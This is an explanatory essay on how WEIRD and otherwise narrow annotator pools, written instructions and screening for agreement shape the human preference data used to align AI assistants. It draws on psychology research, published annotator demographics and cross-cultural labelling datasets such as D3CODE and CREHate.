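# WEIRD samples in AI alignment feedback and the populations they leave out

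## What does WEIRD mean, and how does human feedback shape an AI model?

WEIRD is an acronym from psychology that stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. It describes the societies that supply most participants in psychological research. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, have adopted the term for a similar problem. Companies train AI assistants partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. They have mostly recruited these people, called annotators, online and in English, and much of humanity has had no chance to take part.

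Critics of this arrangement often fail to distinguish three claims: that the annotators are Western, that the norms they apply are Western, and that the resulting models are Western. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, an annotator in Nairobi may apply rules written by a company in San Francisco, and a model may pick up a Western outlook from its training text, regardless of who later rated its answers. Distinguishing these claims requires some background in psychology and machine learning.

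### Narrow samples and unusual people

Psychologists worried about their dependence on students long before anyone coined the term WEIRD. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, quote a researcher who complained in 1946 that the science of human behaviour was "largely the science of the behavior of [college] sophomores". Yet in four leading social psychology journals, the share of articles that used college students still rose from 61% in 1969 to 70% in 1979.

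In 2008 the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett published a count, by country, of the people studied in six leading American psychology journals from 2003 to 2007. Americans made up 68% of the subjects, and 96% came from Western industrialised countries, which held 12% of the world's population. In the main social psychology journal, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan built on Arnett's count when they coined the term WEIRD in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010).

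Later counts show slow change. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, went back to the same journals for 2014 to 2018 and found that the American share had slipped to 62%. Europe accounted for most of the difference, while Africa, Latin America and the Middle East still supplied 1% or less each. Undergraduates were giving way to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who made up 35% of the samples in the social psychology journal. Those workers tend to be younger, more educated, less religious and more liberal than the general population. (AI companies have found many of their annotators through marketplaces of the same kind.)

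More recently, *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023. Western countries supplied 67.6% of all the samples, and about 78% once the 13.1% with no reported country are excluded. These figures and Arnett's 96% do not form a trend, because the journals differ and the British count puts Eastern Europe outside the West. In research on children, *Child development research draws predominantly from North America* (Singh, Basnight-Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports only a modest gain in diversity over a decade.

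A narrow sample can still give the right answer, so none of these counts shows that psychology's findings are wrong. Henrich and colleagues note that people everywhere might hardly differ on the trait in question, or the sample might sit near the middle of the human range, making its results roughly right for most people. The case against WEIRD samples therefore needs two claims. The first is that the samples are unrepresentative, meaning that they leave out most kinds of people. The second is that the people in them are unusual, meaning that they respond differently from the people outside. Arnett's count establishes the first claim but cannot establish the second, which Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), a blog post on the article by Henrich and colleagues, treats as the more controversial.

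Henrich and colleagues supported this claim with experiments from many societies. One tested the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. In the 1960s, a team of anthropologists and psychologists varied the lengths of the lines to find the point at which people in 16 societies judged them equal. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other, the largest gap of the 16 societies. The gap for San foragers in the Kalahari was indistinguishable from zero, so they did not experience the illusion. The team suggested that growing up around carpentered corners makes people's visual systems susceptible to it.

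The other example is closer to values. In the dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous stranger. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing. Across 15 societies, American adults made the highest average offers in the dictator game, nearly double those of the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania, and the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. In the ultimatum game, the Americans came second, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. Theorists had earlier based an evolutionary account of human fairness on the offers that students typically make. Henrich and colleagues imagine that theorists with only Tsimane data would have built a different account, and that someone would eventually have objected that the Tsimane are not typical of humanity. On these measures, Americans are about as atypical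 as the Tsimane, at the opposite end of the range.

This evidence has weaknesses. The Americans in those games were not students, and Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs note that American students make lower dictator offers than other Americans do. On this measure, the students who are the usual research subjects may therefore be less unusual than other Americans. Low offers also may not reflect a different sense of fairness, because people given free money in a strange game may simply understand the game differently. The same doubt arises whenever people in different places rate the same AI answer. Finally, the 2010 review had few direct experiments to support the claim that Americans stand out even among Westerners, and it relied on social statistics such as crime and divorce rates.

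### From two boxes to a scale

Critics of the acronym object mainly to how it encourages people to sort the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. In *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, Ghai argues that humanity does not split neatly into two groups and that "non-WEIRD" is too broad a label for the people it covers. In practice, "non-WEIRD" often means East Asian. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, an analysis of nearly 1.5 million scientific abstracts, describes a tendency to draw conclusions about non-WEIRD cultures in general from data on Confucian societies.

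The replication project Many Labs 2 shows how poorly the labels "WEIRD" and "less WEIRD" can fit countries. It reran 28 psychology studies with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and found that only three of the effects differed clearly between the two groups. To form the groups, the project scored each country on the five letters of the acronym and split them at the average score. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) points out that this put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden but in a different group from Uruguay, and put South Africa with China and India. The project also assigned participants the culture of the country where the research site was, wherever they had grown up. And since every site was either a university or Mechanical Turk, it largely compared educated, digitally literate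 people with one another.

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who wrote the 2010 article, also helped write this criticism. They say they meant the label to raise awareness, not to serve as a theory of what makes societies differ. But when they replaced the two categories with better measures of culture, the effects of culture grew only slightly and the conclusion of Many Labs 2 stayed much the same. They attribute this to the study's design, because half of the original effects had failed to replicate at all and the samples were too alike to reveal much cultural difference. That explanation is plausible, but it still means that Many Labs 2 offers little support to either side.

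One of those better measures came from Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. It covers personal values, which matter for AI feedback because an annotator's view of which answer is better is often a value judgement. The 2010 review covered moral reasoning but deliberately left out personal values, on the ground that everyone already expects those to vary between societies. Muthukrishna and colleagues used the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries to the World Values Survey, an international study that asks national samples about such things as religion, family and politics.

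Their statistic, the fixation index, comes from population genetics, with survey questions replacing genes and answers replacing gene variants. Suppose two thirds of the people in one country answer yes to a question, and one third do in another country of the same size. Two people drawn at random from the combined population will disagree half of the time, and two drawn from the same country will disagree 4/9 of the time. The index is the difference between those figures divided by the larger one, which here is (1/2 − 4/9) ÷ 1/2, or about 0.11. It is 0 when the same share of people say yes in both countries, and 1 when everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. The cultural distance between the countries is the average of the index over all the questions.

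| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Pakistan | 0.178 | 0.240 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Sweden and Norway meet all five WEIRD criteria, yet both are culturally farther from the United States than Brazil or India is. National averages also hide differences within countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues put the average distance between regions within India at 0.11, which is more than the distance between India as a whole and the United States. Some of the regional samples had little more than 100 people, however, and small samples push the index up a little. The measure also counts "agree" and "strongly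 agree" as the same answer, because people in some countries favour extreme answers whatever the question, so it misses differences of degree.

A distance also shows only how much two countries differ, not in what way. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, and about equally far from China, but they are 0.261 apart from each other, farther than the United States is from Egypt. To see how countries differ, researchers often use a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the same survey. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* summarizes its two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end put more weight on religion, the bond between parents and children, and deference to authority than people at the secular-rational end do. The second runs from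 survival values, where economic and physical security come first, to self-expression values, where people give priority to environmental protection, equality and having a say in political and economic decisions.

The 2023 edition of the map covers 111 countries and societies, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. In a note on that edition, the World Values Survey team observes that populations grow more secular and more self-expressive as they become richer and better educated, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". That judgment reflects the values of one part of the map, and a devout reader in Lahore could call the same change a loss. Researchers have since put the survey's questions to language models to find where their answers fall on the map.

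### From a choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. It can then continue almost any passage, but it is not yet a good assistant. Developers usually train it next on example answers that people have written. The stage after that is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The process starts with a prompt, the text that a user types. Suppose a user writes that their parents want them to turn down a job abroad and stay close to home, and asks what to do. The model produces two or more candidate answers. In answer A, the model advises the user to work out what they want from life and then explain the decision kindly to their parents. In answer B, it advises them to talk it over with the family until they find a plan that the parents can accept. An annotator reads both, usually with written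 instructions from the company, and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of records of such choices, which are called preference data.

Annotators cannot judge every answer that a model gives during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. A formula that carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects the scores to the choices:

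P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability that an annotator prefers answer A depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 for answer A gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Developers adjust the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

The formula has one score for each answer and no term for the person choosing. Suppose that on the question about the job abroad, 80% of group X but only 20% of group Y prefer answer A. If annotators from X outnumber those from Y nine to one, 74% of the choices will favour A, and the best-fitting score for A will be about 1.05 higher than the score for B. If the ratio is reversed, A's score will be about 1.05 lower than B's. This difference comes entirely from whom the company recruited. A reward model can favour B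 when the prompt reveals something about the user, but only if the preference data include choices from which it could learn to do so.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with a weight β keeps the assistant close to its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp((rA − rB)/β). If the odds start out even and β is 1, the assistant will answer in the manner of A 74% of the time, which matches the split among the annotators. Developers usually set β much lower. At 0.25, the odds become about 66 to 1, and a view that accounted for a quarter of the choices almost disappears from the answers. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it shifts the answers in the same direction. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant,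 relies on the same formula but trains the assistant directly on the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model.

Values enter a model from the people who wrote its pretraining text and the company that trains it, as well as from annotators. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that even if psychology could test every living person, its theories would still carry Western assumptions. Similarly, an AI company that collected a choice from every living adult would still have written the labelling instructions and selected the pretraining text, and with it the outlook of whoever writes most of what is online. An annotator who would give their own child answer B may pick answer A because the instructions reward respect for the user's independence, and the preference data will not show whether the choice reflects the annotator's values or the instructions.

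Many developers also use AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human annotator and judges candidate answers against written principles. Influence then shifts to the people who wrote the principles and to whatever the judging model learned in its own training. After a product is released, users also rate its answers, often with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers can use those ratings in later training. These ratings come only from people who already have the product and choose to rate its answers.

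## Who gives the feedback, and why these people?

Between 2020 and 2023, several AI developers published figures on the people who provided their preference data. The teams were small and the models are long obsolete, so the figures do not describe the people who rate answers for assistants sold in 2026. The papers are still worth studying because they also explain how the developers found their annotators and what instructions they gave them.

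### The published pools

The earliest figures come from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They hired annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors.

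Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, described its first annotators in two papers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains how the company recruited them, mostly on Mechanical Turk. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives the make-up of the group that worked on harmlessness, who tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave figures on the annotators for its assistant Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). OpenAssistant, an open-source project, relied on unpaid volunteers, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that some of them answered.

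| Annotator pool | Survey replies | Nationality or residence | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino, 5% from each of five other countries | 85% have a degree |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, the rest from seven other countries | 89% have a degree |
| Anthropic, harmlessness (2022) | 115 of 324 | All live in the United States | 64% have a degree; 82% are White |
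| DeepMind, Sparrow (2022) | – | All live in the United Kingdom | All have English as their first language; 81% are White |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 270 of more than 13,500 | Volunteers from around the world | 89% are male; median age 26 |

Some of these percentages are based on very few people. The 22% of InstructGPT annotators who were Filipino were four people. Later writers sometimes overlook this. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that Filipinos and Bangladeshis make up "50% of all crowd workers" at OpenAI, but in the InstructGPT survey they were 44% of a handful of respondents.

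The surveys also count people, but the model is trained on their judgements, and some people supply far more of these than others. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. In its harmlessness group, about 50 of some 300 people made around 80% of the attacks. OpenAssistant also had a small set of power users. If the busiest InstructGPT annotators were American, or Bangladeshi, then the judgements used to train the model had a quite different national make-up from the team, and a survey of the team would not show this.

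Even so, the figures are good enough to test a common claim. In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) assert that preference data come from about a thousand annotators, mostly from WEIRD populations, and that developers choose people of similar cultural backgrounds so that they will agree. The early pools at Anthropic and DeepMind fit the claim about WEIRD populations, but OpenAI's do not. Half of the respondents to OpenAI's 2020 survey, and more than three quarters of those in 2022, came from outside North America and Western Europe. OpenAI also did not pick the InstructGPT team by culture. Ouyang and colleagues write that they could not hire by demographics for legal reasons, and that they tried to widen the team's range by asking candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

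The common trait in these pools is a high level of education. About 33% of Americans had a college degree when Anthropic surveyed its harmlessness group, and the share in that group was about twice as high. In both OpenAI teams it was above 80%. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot, reports that 77% of one group of raters had a degree. Older people are nearly absent. Neither OpenAI survey had a respondent over 65, and Anthropic's had two.

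The first of the three claims, that the annotators are Western, holds for some early models but not for InstructGPT, whose annotation team had more Filipinos and more Bangladeshis than Americans. If InstructGPT's answers leaned towards American values, the annotators' nationalities probably don't explain it. Other possible explanations are the pretraining text, how developers choose annotators, and what they ask annotators to do.

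### Language, platforms and money

InstructGPT's annotators worked on prompts that were at least 96% English, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect the true figure was above 99%. People who could not read English well could not do this work. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) later sought feedback from a wide range of people, but it also took only English speakers.

An English requirement lets in people from the Philippines and Bangladesh, but it strongly affects which people from those countries take part. A Bangladeshi who can compare two long English answers about tax law has probably spent many years in school, and one who finds the work on Upwork has a decent internet connection and some practice with foreign clients. That person may well hold values that few Californians share, but their views are still a poor guide to what Bangladeshis in general think, just as the educated, digitally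 literate samples of Many Labs 2 were a poor guide to cultural difference.

OpenAssistant shows that removing formal barriers is not enough to attract a balanced mix of contributors. Anyone could join, and volunteers wrote in 35 languages, but the messages are overwhelmingly in English and Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source programmers, and the Spanish to publicity from prominent people in Spanish-speaking machine learning.

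Paid platforms narrow the pool in a different way, because they have to operate in a country and be able to pay people there. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk in which 75% of the workers were in the United States and 16% in India. Language cannot explain this split, since Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines also have tens of millions of English speakers. People without an account the platform can pay into cannot take part, however good their English or their judgement.

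Developers have narrowed the pool of workers further for their own convenience. Anthropic invited only workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. It had tried the general and international workforce and found the data considerably worse, though its researchers say they relied on spot-checks and did not study the difference systematically. The difference may have been real, since crowdwork attracts many careless responses. But the company judged workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, which tends to favor a fluent American over a Kenyan who is just as good at telling a helpful answer from an unhelpful one. *STAR* (2024), a later project in which people attacked models and rated the results, also recruited only residents of the United States, "for logistical reasons".

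Cost, however, favours hiring in poorer countries. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers at least California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that data workers in Kenya often earn just a few dollars a day. This gap gives companies an obvious reason to send work to countries with low wages and many English speakers. It probably helps explain why OpenAI's teams include Filipinos and Bangladeshis, although the company does not give cost as its reason.

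Not every outsourced worker supplies preferences, however. One Kenyan whom Koebler interviewed spent eight hours a day describing pornographic video frame by frame, then started a second job posing as a chatbot. Neither job involved choosing between candidate answers. Thousands of Africans could work on a model without any of them judging which of its answers is better.

Cost also limits how many people judge each answer. At OpenAI, a single annotator decided most comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority view of three annotators matched the researchers' 77% of the time, against 72% for one annotator, but they usually chose to spend the money on more comparisons. A dataset built this way contains almost no record of where people disagree. If a Filipino and an American annotator would prefer different answers, the dataset records only the preference of whichever one got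 the task.

### Instructions

Annotators also work under instructions, which can override their own preferences. When OpenAI's contractors were producing training data for InstructGPT, the company told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same contractor could then correctly reject an answer they would have chosen earlier, without any change in their own values.

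The written rules contain much moral content. OpenAI's guidance for the final evaluations defined harmlessness to include treating people with kindness, not denigrating members of certain groups, not promoting illegal activity, and not writing sexual or violent content unless the user asks for it. Most of this would find wide support. The rule for borderline cases depends more on the annotators' own preferences, because it told them to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

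That rule favours answer A on the question about the job abroad. A customer assistant serves the customer, so it treats the user as the client and the parents as outsiders. The rule isn't explicitly about individualism, and whoever wrote it may not have had that in mind.

OpenAI gave some thought to foreign users. It warned annotators in its instructions that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one. These corrections address what words refer to but do not change the moral standard.

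OpenAssistant went further in asking people to set their own views aside. It told volunteers to reward replies that followed its guidelines and not to rank them by personal beliefs. Replies had to respect the law of Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the volunteer's own country, and the definition of hate speech referred to the groups those laws protect. If a user asked for an opinion, the assistant was to present at least two common viewpoints and endorse none of them. A volunteer who believed that a religious question had one right answer was therefore supposed to favour a reply that treated it as open. This neutrality is also a moral position, and many people reject it.

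Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that lying is not helpful. Its American workers therefore applied their own intuitions, whereas OpenAI's international team applied rules written in San Francisco. Western norms arguably shaped both models, but replacing the annotators would have made much more difference at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

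It is hard to say how much more. Lodoen and Orchard cite earlier research on "instruction bias", in which annotators pick up the habits of whoever wrote the instructions, which can make a model look better than it is. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions change the data. A direct test would give two groups from the same country different instructions, give two groups from different countries the same instructions, and compare how much the annotators' choices differ within each pair.

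### Hiring people who agree

Stiennon and colleagues openly defined a good summary by their own judgement, and hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. They were strict about this standard because annotators in an earlier project had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought rather poor, and the model had learned to produce them.

New annotators therefore went through paid training. For some of the comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. The process was meant to produce annotators who could stand in for the researchers. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (77% and 73% of the time, roughly equal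 given the margins of error).

The InstructGPT team used a similar test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on each task. The researchers also marked candidates' written replies to delicate prompts out of 7, with a soft cut-off of 6.

A test like this can filter people by their values even if nobody intends it. Suppose, for example, that the test has 20 items and a pass mark of 15. Applicants who share the researchers' norms match their labels on 85% of items. Other applicants are just as careful but have different norms, and match on 70%. If each item is an independent trial, the like-minded applicants pass 93% of the time and the others 42% of the time. With equal numbers of applicants from each group, the like-minded make up 93 ÷ (93 + 42), or 69%, of those who pass.

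A pass mark of 17 would raise that to 86%. Keeping the mark at 75% but lengthening the test to 100 items would have the same effect, because fewer of the people who disagree would then pass by luck. Making the test a more reliable measure of agreement therefore also makes it filter people more effectively by their values.

Training then amplifies the skew from the filter. Suppose that in the job-abroad example, 80% of the like-minded group and 20% of the other group prefer answer A. The applicants as a whole would split evenly, but 61% of the choices from the people hired would be for A, even though nobody set out to favour either group. In the ideal case from the previous section, with even starting odds and a β of 0.25, the finished assistant would give answers like A about 87% of the time.

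The match rates here are invented, and the best available evidence suggests that the effect on InstructGPT was modest. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and used none of their judgements in training. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the screened team, and agreed with one another slightly more often (77% against 73%). If screening had produced a team with peculiar tastes, the unscreened annotators should have liked InstructGPT less.

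That result counts in OpenAI's favour, but the comparison was an easy one because GPT-3 often ignored what the user had asked for, and people with very different values can agree that an assistant should follow instructions. Only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgement, and about 8% asked for opinions. The unscreened group also came through the same English-language vendors. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the two groups would have judged questions on which cultures differ.

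It is also unclear how much the filtering achieved. When Stiennon and colleagues left out workers with poorer agreement, their reward model did not improve. An agreement score cannot distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one who sees things differently. Giving applicants some of the same items twice, a few days apart, would help separate them, since careless people contradict themselves more often.

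Anthropic chose crowdworkers who wrote well and held interesting conversations, assuming that they would also be good judges of answers. It did not select for agreement with its researchers, and the crowdworkers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. This approach leaves more room for dissent than OpenAI's test did, but it probably favours the educated and certainly favours people who are at ease in written English.

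Once hired, annotators need enough time and security to act on their own views. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by a union and an advocacy group, suggests that many have neither. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. A rushed worker who is unsure of the task has an incentive to guess what the checker wants.

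The survey covers many kinds of data work, and both organisations campaign on the subject. OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators were much happier. Of the 19 who replied, 17 thought their pay was fair, and all were glad to have done the work. But OpenAI did not ask whether they ever chose an answer they thought was worse.

### Specialists and AI judges

Since then, demand has shifted towards experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that supply companies including OpenAI and Meta with programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate their models. Rates can reach $150 an hour or more, ten times the median wage in the survey of American data workers.

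As models improve, fewer people can tell whether their answers are right. A crowdworker can judge a summary of a Reddit post, but only someone with legal training can reliably spot the flaw in a draft contract. On questions that need specialist knowledge, expertise matters far more than whether the annotator represents humanity, and a random sample of the world's adults would do very badly.

Expert tasks also involve value judgements. A doctor who compares two answers about a dying patient checks the medicine, but also has to judge how bluntly the assistant should speak and whether it should address the patient or the family. Medical training settles only the medical question. If companies collect these judgements only from people with advanced credentials, the pool becomes even more educated than the early ones were. It need not become more Western, since there are excellent doctors in Lagos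 and Lahore, but that depends on where the brokers look and whose credentials they accept.

AI feedback changes the range of people in a different way, by replacing some human judgements with a model's. In a sense, developers have always relied on it, because a reward model is itself an AI judge. The InstructGPT team ranked answers to about 33,000 training prompts, and the resulting reward model then scored answers in 256,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. Full AI feedback also removes people from the ranking step. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, constitutional AI, in late 2022 and used it to judge harmlessness.

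One effect of using a single model as the judge is to remove disagreement. Any two of InstructGPT's annotators differed on more than a quarter of the comparisons they shared, and some of this variation reached the reward model. A single model has the same tendencies in every comparison, so if it slightly favours answer A, there are no annotators from other countries to offset that bias.

An AI judge removes several of the barriers described above. The people whose views it applies don't need a payment account or fluent English. A farming community could, in theory, agree on a few principles in its own language, and a developer could have the AI judge apply them to a million comparisons at little cost. Mihalcea and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which models generate preference data by talking with people from various cultures. They also warn that when AI systems trained from a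 Western perspective label the data for later ones, the skew carries over.

That warning applies to the farming community too. Suppose one of its principles is that the assistant should show respect for elders. The judging model would still have to use its own training to decide whether answer A, with its kind explanation to the parents, is respectful enough.

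## Do people from different cultures judge AI outputs differently?

Hiring annotators from more countries changes a model only if the new annotators choose differently from the old ones. Researchers can test this by asking people in several countries to judge the same items.

Four datasets published in 2023 and 2024 compare judgements across cultures on a large scale. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the biggest, records how offensive people found social media comments. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, which records whether people considered posts hate speech. For *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), volunteers judged either hate speech or everyday behaviour, such as going to church, on a website that tells visitors how their answers compare with other people's. Only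 the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers an AI system's output. Its raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers.

| Dataset | Items | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | 4,309 | 21, in eight regions |
| CREHate | 1,580 posts | 1,061 | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, United Kingdom, United States |
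| NLPositionality | 300 actions and 300 posts | 1,096 | 87 |
| DICES, larger part | 990 conversations | 173 | India, United States |

All four projects ran online and in English, so they compare people who could plausibly have found annotation work anyway. Like Many Labs 2, they probably understate how much whole populations differ. Unlike in the PRISM and Community Alignment projects, participants did not choose between candidate answers.

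### Countries and individuals

D3CODE gives the clearest idea of how large the differences between regions are. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores ranging from 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries to 1.19 in Arab countries, on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). That gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small. With so many participants, even small gaps could be statistically significant, and 25 of the 28 differences between pairs of regions were.

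North America and Western Europe gave similar scores, but so did Oceania and the Asian group, so the differences do not simply separate Western from non-Western regions. People in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to find less of the material offensive, but this trend is significant only without the Chinese participants. They gave unusually low scores, and more than two thirds were between 30 and 50, so they may have been an odd sample.

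Half of the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, which partly tests whether regional differences come from annotators' values or from their instructions. The definition narrowed the differences only slightly (the F statistic, which compares them with chance, fell from 19 to 15). Longer instructions might reduce them further, since this definition covered only the top of the scale.

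Davani and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to estimate how much ratings varied between individuals, countries and regions. The model treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, separate effects for the comment, region, country and person, and a remainder. Because each person rated 40 comments, the researchers could distinguish someone who is strict about everything from someone who happened to get nasty comments. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%.

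Individual variation is therefore about eleven times as large as the variation between countries and regions combined. On these figures, if one country is a standard deviation stricter than average and another is a standard deviation more lenient, a random person from the strict country will be stricter than a random person from the lenient one only about two times in three.

Country still matters for training data, because hiring more people averages out their individual differences but not a leaning they share. On the same figures, once a pool from a single country has more than about eleven annotators, the national leaning typically shifts the average more than chance differences in who was hired. The model also captures only how strict people are in general. If two countries were equally strict but objected to different comments, that difference would be part of the remainder.

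*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in 28,632 harm ratings that 593 people gave to 1,000 items in the DIVE dataset. Ethnicity, age, gender and cultural zone together explained about 4% of the variation. Differences in how strict individual raters were explained about 18%, and the items and their topics explained about 22%, which leaves more than half unexplained.

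### How two panels reach opposite labels

CREHate separates nationality from individual opinion in another way. Five people from each country judged each post, and their majority vote became that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, but some disagreement would occur even without cultural differences, because any two panels of five people will sometimes disagree. To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 judgements on each post and repeatedly drew panels of five at random, regardless of country. The random panels agreed with each other 81% of the time and the national panels 78.8%, so nationality added only about two percentage points of disagreement.

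Pairs of countries varied widely around that average. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7% of posts, more than the random panels did, but Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74%. Countries also agreed on more of the posts from an existing, mostly American collection (80.5%) than of those the researchers gathered from the other four countries (76.2%), so studies that use American material probably miss some disagreement. D3CODE, by contrast, overstates disagreement, because its designers deliberately picked many ambiguous comments.

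One of the British posts reads, "A pikey calling someone uneducated. The irony is painful." The British panel labelled it hate speech and the Australian panel did not. "Pikey" is a British slur for Gypsies and Travellers, so a British reader sees an attack on an ethnic group, while an Australian who does not know the word sees one stranger mocking another's education. The two panels may have applied the same standard to different readings of the post. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the American, Singaporean and South African panels also called it hate speech. With only five votes per country, the labels could differ because three people in Britain and two in Australia considered the post hate speech.

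The disagreement over one comment in D3CODE looks more like a clash of values. The comment asks whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Raters from North America, Latin America, India and the Arab countries labelled it offensive, while those from Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Asian group did not. Even here, the North Americans may have objected to the condemnation of gay people and the Egyptians to something else, and the labels don't include their reasons. A region's label could also be based on as few as three raters.

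Differences within a country can be at least as large as differences between countries. In a second part of DICES, with 350 conversations and only American raters, the majority disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the expert saw a danger that the majority did not. In CREHate, no two countries differed on more than 26% of posts. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a company's choice between expert and ordinary raters may matter as much as its choice of countries.

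### Evidence of agreement

The study closest to everyday use of an assistant found almost no difference between raters of different nationalities. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected preferences on 2,262 dilemmas of the kind people bring to a chatbot. In one, a manager whose team fears layoffs asks whether to admit being just as frightened. Ten people chose between two actions for each dilemma. English and American raters both chose the assertive action 49% of the time, and raters of other nationalities chose it 46% of the time. All three groups chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Gender and age also made little difference, though raters under 35 chose the empathetic action slightly more often.

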